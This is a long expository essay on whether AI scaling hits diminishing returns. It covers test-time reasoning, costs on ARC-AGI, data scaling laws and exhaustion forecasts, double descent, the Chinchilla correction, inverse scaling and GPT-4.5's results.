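The level at which they flatten can change without further training. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model did poorly until the company changed two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available as it played, and the other condensed its history when it grew long.

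The next model showed a similar gap. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, using the organisation's standard software around the model. With different software, the score was 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026). A forecaster who took the lower score as the most the model could achieve with its fixed knowledge would have badly underestimated it.

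These games also expose a gap in the original argument. A model's parameters stay fixed during a run, but a model that acts gets new information from the game, just as a model that runs software tests gets results showing which of its attempts failed.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning can lower accuracy. In one example, models had to count an apple and an orange despite irrelevant probabilities in the question. On questions like this, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfectly accurate without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. When the distraction was computer code instead, o3 improved as the researchers raised its reasoning budget, while Claude Opus 4 dropped to about 80%.

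In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, several models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% on counting questions with five distractions. In that experiment the researchers let the model choose how much to write, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. This comparison doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model may write more after it has made a mistake. R1's accuracy showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, but Claude Opus 4's fell under both conditions.

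Gema and colleagues had designed these tasks to find failures, and the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests with extended reasoning. Their results refute the idea that more reasoning always helps, but they don't show that it usually hurts. Training can also change whether longer reasoning helps or hurts. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy fell sharply with longer reasoning until researchers rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers. The retrained model benefited from reasoning, though it did best when the reasoning was only about 35 to 40 tokens long.

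### What each step costs

Even where the curve keeps rising, further gains may require too much compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued this in *The Scaling Paradox*, the Forethought essay that discusses o1's straight line. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute required. If every tenfold increase adds 20 points, going from 20% to 80% takes three steps and 1,000 times the compute. Starting from 1 unit, the first step adds 9 units, the second 90 and the third 900.

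In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord added that the results from repeated sampling, which is brute force, also look like straight lines on log-x charts. OpenAI's chart therefore could not show whether o1 did better than brute force, although Ord guessed that it did. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be better evidence. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, doubled the slope for chess programs.

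Ord's main example was o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored about 76% on the first ARC-AGI test at a lower compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. At the higher setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task and wrote about 137 pages per attempt, by Ord's count, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. Each task cost roughly $3,000, while an untrained person would do it for about $3.

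Ord calculated that if the cost of a given result fell fourfold a year, a thousandfold fall would take about five years. His best guess was that AI systems would take years, but fewer than six, to beat o3's score at the same cost as a human.

Prices then fell much faster than he had assumed. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a DeepLearning.AI report from December 2025, puts the cost of o3's score a year earlier at roughly $4,500 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro passed that score for about $12 per task. The starting price is uncertain, since Ord (2025) noted that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for o3's lower setting from $20 to $200. But even a starting price of $3,000 would imply a 250-fold fall in a year. The new price was still about four times the human one, so this result contradicted the rate of decline Ord had assumed but didn't refute his forecast.

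One puzzle test could be unusual, because developers work hard on famous benchmarks, but a broader measure also shows costs falling rapidly. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before. At that rate, costs fall a thousandfold in about two years, and a result that now costs ten times the available budget would fit within it in about eight months. Each step still costs a multiple of the last, as Ord said, but every step gets cheaper over time.

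Total spending per task can also mislead, because newer models take on bigger tasks. A person costs ten times as much for ten hours of work as for one, but that doesn't mean the returns are diminishing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost as a share of what a human would cost for the same task. If that share stays low as tasks grow, the gains don't depend on an unsustainable rise in spending. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrated the idea with invented data, so the claim still had to be tested with real measurements.

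### A proof on the third day

A costly run can be worthwhile if the answer is valuable enough and easy to check. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (November 2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a solution to a quantum computing problem that had been open since 2008. Its research system, which ran many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

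The conjecture concerns polynomials that take bits as inputs and have values between 0 and 1. It states that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies enough, at least one bit must have a sizeable influence on it, however many bits there are. This would mean that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

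The proof drew on existing ideas from several mathematicians, so in a sense the system did rearrange what was already known. That was enough to settle a question on which some researchers had built their whole research programmes, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it.

One success can't show how performance changes with thinking time, or how often runs of this length fail. Aaronson also didn't know how much credit belonged to PSI's software rather than the model. But after the system found a proof, PSI set it to work on related problems, and in the process it improved the original result twice.

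## Training on more data

Most of what a language model can draw on comes from its training data, however long it spends on a problem. Sceptics have argued that more data soon stops helping, because the learner's design becomes the limit, and that developers will run out of data. These two claims need separate tests.

### The square-root rule

When someone flips a bent coin n times to estimate how often it lands heads, the typical error shrinks as 1/√n, as it did for scores in the chess matches. Four times as many flips halve the error, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. The same rule holds for any average of independent observations of one quantity.

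Theorists derived similar curves for machine learning. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, review this work. Most of the theorists expected error to fall as a power of the number of training examples, m, with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. They also expected a model of fixed size to run out of capacity, which adds a constant:

error = α·m^β + γ

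Here γ is the error that remains once the model has learned all it can. With β at −0.5, α at 1 and γ at 10%, the error is 20% after 100 examples, 11% after 10,000 and 10.1% after a million. Beyond that, more data can barely reduce the error, and a large improvement requires a better design.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model stays the same size and that every new example is evidence about the same question. The second assumption holds for estimating how often a coin lands heads, but mostly not for learning from language and photographs, because a new example often concerns something that none of the earlier ones covered.

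### A billion words

Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker and had to choose between better algorithms and more data (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001). Their task was to pick the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the correct answers, so they could collect a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They tested the learning algorithms on a million words of the Wall Street Journal and averaged the results over ten such sets.

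All four of Banko and Brill's learners kept improving up to a billion words, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Researchers had good reason to expect less. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper, first plotted accuracy up to a million words on an ordinary axis, and the curve seemed to level off, as a logarithmic curve always does on such an axis. Earlier studies of sentence parsing, which stopped at about the same size, had also seemed to show a plateau.

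The worst learner, when trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. A trivial learner that counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion, so comparisons of designs on small data sets had been misleading.

Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that was missing from the training data, which more text could fix. In 42%, the nearby words that the learner used were not enough to determine the answer. More text would not fix those errors, so the saturation argument was right about them, at least until someone built a learner that used more of the sentence.

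The extra data also had to be labelled correctly. When a committee of classifiers labelled most of the text, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.9% as the amount of this text grew. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%.

### Three hundred million images

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) drew the general lesson from such results that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. One of its examples was a program that removed unwanted objects from photographs and filled the gaps with pieces of other photographs. The program worked poorly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well when it had millions. The paper also made its own saturation claim, that for many tasks a billion or so examples essentially cover every distinction people care about.

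Computer vision researchers were slow to follow the advice. For more than five years, they trained ever larger networks on ImageNet, a set of about a million labelled photographs. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) instead used 300 million images from Google. An algorithm had labelled them, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained a 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then adapted each version to find objects in pictures. Each time the data roughly tripled, accuracy rose by about the same amount.

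Another group had earlier found that object detection performance leveled off at 100 million images. Sun and colleagues attributed this mainly to the group's smaller networks, although its photographs had also all come from one website. Their own results fit that explanation, since switching from ImageNet to the larger set added 3 percentage points for a 152-layer network but only 1.87 for a 50-layer one.

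The gains were still small for the effort. Training on about 250 times as many images raised the 101-layer network's score on a standard detection test from 34.3 to 36.7. Sun and colleagues thought this result understated the value of the data, because they had tuned their methods on small datasets and had time for only four passes through the images. Those passes took two months on 50 processors.

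Later work tested larger datasets. A survey, *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), notes that a similar study of Instagram photographs also found logarithmic gains, and that model capacity seemed to be the bottleneck. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that training on nearly 3 billion images produced a better model than training on a smaller set. The model was already better before either training run had repeated any images, so the new images or labels must have been better in some way, and quantity doesn't explain the whole gain.

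### Slower than theory, for longer

Hestness and colleagues measured such curves in four fields, using about 50 years of processor time. They trained models on subsets of the data whose sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude, and for each subset they searched for the model size that suited it.

| Task | Exponent | Reduction from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
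| Square-root rule | −0.5 | 68% | 4 times |
| Image classification | −0.31 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.30 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.13 | 26% | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% | about 39,000 times |

The last row shows test loss and the others show error rates, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, each new example clearly helped learners much less than the theoretical square-root rule implied, although adding examples kept helping for far longer.

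When the researchers held the model fixed, they did find the plateau that theory predicted. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million levelled off at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend on larger data sets.

Changing a network's design mattered less than the saturation argument suggests. Two quite different kinds of network had nearly the same exponent for predicting words, and a better design lowered the error curve without making it steeper. Some apparent plateaus came from poor training settings. The word models' error began to drift above its trend at about a tenth of the full data set, and the researchers closed much of the gap by adjusting the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each update).

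### Why rare cases stretch the curve

The classical argument is roughly right about a single rare case. If the case makes up a fraction p of all examples, a training set of many more than 1/p examples will almost certainly include it. But a large model can learn millions of cases, and their frequencies vary enormously. The image set that Sun and colleagues used had more than 2 million pictures of flowers and 131 of train conductors. A random sample of 10 million images from that set would contain about four train conductors. Halevy and colleagues had warned against discarding rare cases, because they are "individually rare but collectively frequent".

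A simple calculation shows what this does to the curve. Rank the cases by frequency, and suppose the k-th makes up a share of the data proportional to k^(−(1+a)). If a model learns a case the first time it meets it, n examples teach it roughly the cases with a share above 1/n, which are the first n^(1/(1+a)). The cases it has not met add up to a share proportional to

n^(−a/(1+a))

and that share is its error. When a is 1, the exponent is −0.5, the same as in the square-root rule. When a is 0.1, rare cases make up much more of the total and the exponent is −0.09, about what Hestness and colleagues found for language. Many fast curves average out to a slow one, as they did when models made repeated attempts at a mixture of easy and hard problems. The curve has no plateau until the model runs out of room or the data runs out of new cases.

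Pessimists can cite *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how often concepts appeared in the training data of image-and-text models with how well the models handled them. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by about the same factor. That is very hard to do for a concept that hardly appears on the web, and collecting more data of every kind is a very expensive way to do it.

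The first argument's premise about fixed models was correct, but its forecast was wrong for text, images and speech over the ranges these researchers tested, because they could enlarge the model along with the data. Hestness and colleagues did not reach the irreducible loss on any real task.

### Forecasts of exhaustion

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) added dates to the second argument in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated that language training sets were growing by more than 50% a year and the stock of text by about 7%. High-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, totalled roughly 9 trillion words, and the largest training set already had about 2 trillion. They concluded that developers would exhaust the high-quality text before 2026, the low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

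The forecast assumed that existing trends would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data. *Will we run out of ML data?*, the forecasters' own summary of the work, called these assumptions unrealistic.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* revised the forecast in 2024, estimating usable public text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate for when all of it would be used moved to 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. Two findings accounted for most of the change. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be better training material than hand-picked collections, which multiplied the estimate of good text by five. Models could also be trained on the same text several times, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five.

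This large correction moved the date back by only about four years because training sets in the 2022 forecast doubled every 16 months. At that rate, ten times as much text lasts only a little over four years longer. The date also depends on commercial choices, since developers often train a smaller model on more text than is efficient to make it cheaper to run. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter as the efficient ratio, the date moves to 2027, and at a hundred times it moves to 2025.

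Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) set out the pessimistic case as one side of an imaginary debate. The sceptic extrapolates scaling curves and concludes that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations. That would require 100,000 times more data than developers seemed to have, a gap too large for a few doublings in efficiency to close. Patel gave the sceptic a 30% chance of being right, and gave a 70% chance that scaling, along with better algorithms and hardware, would produce human-level AI by 2040.

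The size of that gap depends on the estimate of the stock of text. With the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^35 operations call for about 6 × 10^17 tokens, some 2,000 times Epoch AI's later estimate of the stock. Careful filtering would not supply that much text. The weaker premise is that research-level work needs so much training. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach 5 × 10^28 operations, a two-millionth of the sceptic's figure, only in 2028, but an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026.

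Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this argument in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet, and he compared data to a fossil fuel. He predicted that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, would end in its familiar form. He did not predict that progress would end, and he named AI agents, data generated by models and longer thinking as possible successors to pre-training.

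### Reading the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested how well repeating text can make up for a limited supply of it. They trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters and as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. In one comparison, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. Fresh text therefore still helped well past the billion or so examples that Halevy and colleagues had thought sufficient for many tasks.

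The researchers fitted a formula in which each repeat is worth a little less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the text is worth as much as

U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens. They estimated R* at about 15.

| Passes over the text | Worth as much fresh text as | Average value of a token read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time the original | 100% |
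| 4 | 3.7 times | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 37% |
| Unlimited | 16 times | approaches zero |

Under this formula, the benefit of repeating a dataset plateaus and can never exceed that of having 16 times as much fresh text. Even that limit is optimistic, because in some runs with very many passes, such as 44, the loss began to rise partway through training. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes several passes, so multiplying it by 16 would count those passes twice.

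However, the plateau depends on the training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how to train when data is fixed and computing power is unlimited. With regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, loss kept falling as models grew. The paper used this trend to estimate the lowest loss the method could reach. Combining several independently trained models into an ensemble lowered that limit. Together, these methods matched the ordinary approach with about a fifth of the data.

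Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so they trained a model one-eighth its size to imitate it. The smaller model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. When they continued training a model on mathematical text, their methods used data 17.5 times as efficiently as the standard approach.

These experiments used 200 million tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. The fitted curves imply that the fivefold saving will persist at larger scales, but that is an extrapolation. Banko and Brill's results are a reason for caution, because letting several learners vote helped when training text was scarce but reduced accuracy on the largest training sets. Ensembles may help future developers only to the extent that computing power outgrows the supply of text.

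### Choosing better text and finding more

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that error could in principle fall faster than a power law if developers could rank examples by how much a model would learn from them and discard the least useful. The paper's experiments on images partly achieved this. However, a good ranking is hard to find, and a developer who is short of data has less to discard.

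Measured gains for language were smaller. In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which discarding poor text helped less than tripling the data set, and another in which selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. They did not expect much from such methods. But selection had already greatly affected their own forecast, because filtering allowed ordinary web pages to count as good text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering mainly helps when the source is noisy, which may explain part of the difference.

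They also found that mixing Python code with prose in the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

Developers can also look for text beyond the public web. In the discussion on Econlib, gwern recalled people claiming between 2020 and 2022 that models had already used all available text. Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets, didn't even include Twitter. Gwern expected that once developers wanted data badly enough, they would license archives, filter more heavily and pay people to write.

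Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay running out of training data by only about a year and a half, and would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is far too slow to supply text in bulk. At gwern's example rate of $20 for a thousand words, a billion dollars buys 50 billion words, less than half a per cent of the text used to train Llama 3. Paid writing makes more sense for rare subjects, where a small amount of text can multiply the number of examples.

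Larger models can also delay the slowdown from a shortage of text. Epoch AI calculated that with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still improve models by adding parameters, gaining as much as they would from a hundredfold increase in efficiently used compute. After that, the gains would level off.

### What the laboratories have used

The premises of the second argument have held up better than those of the first. Public human text is finite, and developers' use of it has grown much faster than the supply. The forecast dates have been less reliable. The 2022 forecast is hard to judge because its definition of high-quality text fell out of use, and the range forecast in 2024 extends to 2032.

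A rough projection agrees with the later forecast. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and the efficient amount of data grows as the square root of compute, or about fivefold every two years. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a leading model would use 75 trillion in 2026 and 375 trillion in 2028, just past Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. Nobody outside the companies can check whether leading models match the 2026 figure. Meta published the size of Llama 3's training set, but OpenAI and Google did not publish the sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

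The same secrecy makes it hard to say whether scarce text has slowed progress. Models without reasoning training may have improved more slowly because good text was scarce, or because developers used their computing power elsewhere. Gwern had the same difficulty interpreting the disappointing training runs of November 2024. The new models might have fallen short of the scaling curves, but they might also have had too little computing power to show a large gain, or have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on useful tasks. Neither of the last two explanations would be evidence of a data shortage, and the press reports didn't contain enough detail to rule them out.

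## Training larger models

Textbooks long warned that enlarging a model would eventually make it worse. A model with more adjustable numbers than data points can fit the data perfectly, including the noise, so its error on new cases should fall at first as the model grows, and then rise. This is a stronger claim than diminishing returns, in which extra size keeps helping but by less each time.

### Ten points and an eleventh

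Suppose a quantity rises by exactly 1 every day, and someone measures it for ten days with a typical error of 1 in each reading. They want to predict its true value on the eleventh day and can fit a polynomial with one to ten coefficients.

| Fitted curve | Coefficients | Error from the wrong shape | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
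| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | 0 | 430 |

The flat line is too rigid to follow the trend. The ninth-degree polynomial fits all ten readings exactly, so it magnifies their small errors into an absurd forecast.

Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average. The average squared error is the sum of the two:

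average squared error = bias² + variance

In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat brought this formula to neural network researchers. They concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", and that the networks of the time were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, whatever hardware they ran on. The formula alone doesn't imply that low bias requires high variance, since it allows both to fall together.

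Their own experiments were less clear than their conclusion. They trained networks on sets of 200 handwritten digits, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random, and varied the number of hidden units (the processing units between input and output) up to 24. Variance rose at first but dipped in the largest networks. Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to incomplete training. Neal (2019) noted in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of the same graph.

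Each training set contained 2,000 target values (ten outputs for each of 200 digits), and any network with eight or more hidden units had more weights than that. The largest networks were therefore well inside the range where the textbook argument predicted trouble. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) repeated such measurements with modern networks and found that bias and variance both fell as the networks grew wider.

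### An earlier verdict on extra layers

Researchers had doubted the value of larger networks well before 1992, for a different reason. A perceptron, the neural network of the 1950s and 1960s, computes many simple features of a picture, multiplies each by a weight and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights but not the features, which the designer chooses. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) observed that these machines could handle very simple problems but that their performance deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and that making them bigger or running them longer seldom helped much.

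They also proved that some of the limits were real. For example, a perceptron whose features each cover only a small patch of the picture cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece. A long figure can be in two pieces that a change at either end would join. Each change alone must then raise the perceptron's total above the threshold for answering "yes". Making both changes splits the figure again, but because no feature covers both ends, the two increases add up and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes".

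The theorem still holds, but in their final chapter Minsky and Papert added an intuitive judgment that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile, and asked other researchers to confirm or reject it. Later researchers rejected it. With backpropagation, a method for working out how each weight in every layer contributes to the error, a network could learn its own features. Minsky and Papert had proved their theorem for fixed features, and their judgment wrongly assumed that the features of multilayer networks would be fixed too.

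### Memorising noise and still learning

The textbook argument about noise lasted longer. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested it in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, so that there was no pattern to learn. A network with 1.6 million parameters still fitted all 50,000 training images, but its accuracy on new images was about 10%, no better than guessing.

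The same network, trained on the correct labels, also reached 100% accuracy on the training images. This time it classified about 86% of new images correctly without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation, and 89% with them. Its capacity to memorise was the same with either set of labels, so capacity alone could not predict its accuracy on new images. The standard theoretical bounds, which depend on that capacity, were true but not useful here. *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that a theory has to account for the data and the training method as well as the architecture.

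Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, then plotted test error before and after a model becomes large enough to fit its training data perfectly. They trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 handwritten digits and increased its number of features. Test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every example and its predictions on new digits were worthless. With still more features, the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

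Their explanation is that a model at the peak has essentially one way to fit the data, even if that fit is contorted. A larger model has many, and the training method tends to produce a smooth one. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the overall size of the coefficients (on a suitable scale) fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve was visibly smoother.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks for image recognition and translation. They also found that test error could fall, rise and fall again as a network of fixed size kept training. They used effective model complexity instead of parameter count, defining it as the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set, so adding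 data can push a model onto the peak and make it temporarily worse.

### What the parameter count missed

It was wrong to assume that a model's number of parameters measures its complexity. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the examples of double descent that Belkin and colleagues had found outside neural networks. In one, Belkin and colleagues had enlarged a decision tree until it fitted the data, then averaged more and more trees. Both steps add parameters, but only the first makes the model more flexible. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak in test error by changing when they switched from the first step to the second.

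Something similar happens in linear regression. With 100 data points and 1,000 features, the usual method picks the solution with the smallest coefficients, which amounts to fitting only 100 numbers. The other features give the method better material for building those 100. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against the effective number of parameters the model used on new data, the double descent curve became a single U. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies a related measure to neural networks and finds that the measure falls as networks grow beyond the size at which they fit the training data perfectly.

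So the older premise, that a model can be too flexible for its data, still holds. People who predicted that large networks must fail were right about that but measured flexibility badly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to about three decades before Belkin and colleagues and shows it in a plain linear model.

Double descent also doesn't explain why large language models work. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had fewer parameters (175 billion) than training tokens (300 billion), and most of its text appeared only once in training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. For those models, the useful question was how much a given increase in size would improve them.

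### Too large for their text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues gave the first detailed answer to how developers should divide extra compute between model size and training text. They estimated that a developer with a hundred times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, with 530 billion, were both larger than GPT-3 but were trained on roughly as much text.

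Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this, finding that model size and the amount of training text should each grow about tenfold. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of the training steps over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the schedule to the length of each run.

In the Chinchilla formula, enlarging the model shrinks only the term for model size, A/N^α, so following the old advice made training less efficient. The table uses Besiroglu and colleagues' values.

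| Parameters | Loss with 300 billion tokens | Loss with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | 1.95 | 1.82 |

If the training text is fixed at 300 billion tokens, increasing a model's size from 100 billion to a trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.04, and making it even larger can lower the loss by at most another 0.03. If the amount of text grows with the model, the same increase from 100 billion to a trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.08. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on enough text reaches a lower loss than a trillion-parameter model trained on too little, and uses two-thirds of the compute.

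Gains tapered as models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, and the formula puts the whole gain at about 0.02. Much of that taper came from spending compute on more parameters instead of more training data. DeepMind showed this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60% for Gopher.

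The correction also made capable models cheaper to use. Gwern explained in the Econlib discussion that small models, which are cheap to run, suddenly became much better than people had expected in 2020. Under the earlier advice, models would have been far larger, often around ten times more expensive by gwern's guess, and fewer people would have used them.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

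A falling test loss doesn't guarantee that every ability improves. In 2022, researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, an effect known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One task was to write a famous saying with a different ending. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to finish it the usual way.

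In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the same eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered, while on four it was still falling at the largest size. They suggested that a medium-sized model is capable enough to be misled by a distraction in the task, but only a larger one is capable enough to ignore it. The six recoveries show that it is risky to extrapolate a decline beyond the sizes tested, though increasing size did not reverse every decline.

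### The wall of 2022

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known claim that scaling was running out. He argued that the scaling curves measured how well models predict words, not comprehension, and that they were only observations, which might stop holding as Moore's law arguably had. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", because models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

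Both premises were reasonable, but the evidence for a wall was weaker. Some of it came from DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3, including Gopher, which was trained on too little text for its size. The Chinchilla paper showed this less than three weeks after the essay appeared.

GPT-4 followed a year later. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so loss was still falling as expected with more compute. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 95.3% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored 70% and 85.5%.

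On a test of truthfulness built around common misconceptions, however, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pre-training. It improved much more when OpenAI trained it further on human feedback. On that measure, Marcus was roughly right that making models larger would not help much, but his essay was wrong as a general forecast about the next generation of models.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

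In November 2024, Bloomberg, which Sumner quoted on Econlib, reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training a very large model called Orion in September, and that the model had fallen short of the company's hopes, notably on unfamiliar coding questions. Two other leading companies were reportedly also seeing diminishing returns.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, said that each half-step in the version number meant roughly ten times more pre-training compute. Gwern had pointed out beforehand that the big leaps, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about a hundred times more compute, and that a tenfold increase would bring subtler gains. This is consistent with the Chinchilla formula, in which ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor and a hundred times removes more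 than half.

OpenAI's own figures compare the new model with GPT-4o, and with o3-mini, a much cheaper model that it had trained to reason at length.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so more pre-training probably still helped, although the two models differed in other ways. The improvement was largest on questions that depend on knowing a fact. Training a cheaper model to reason improved results in mathematics far more. GPT-4.5 also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within five months.

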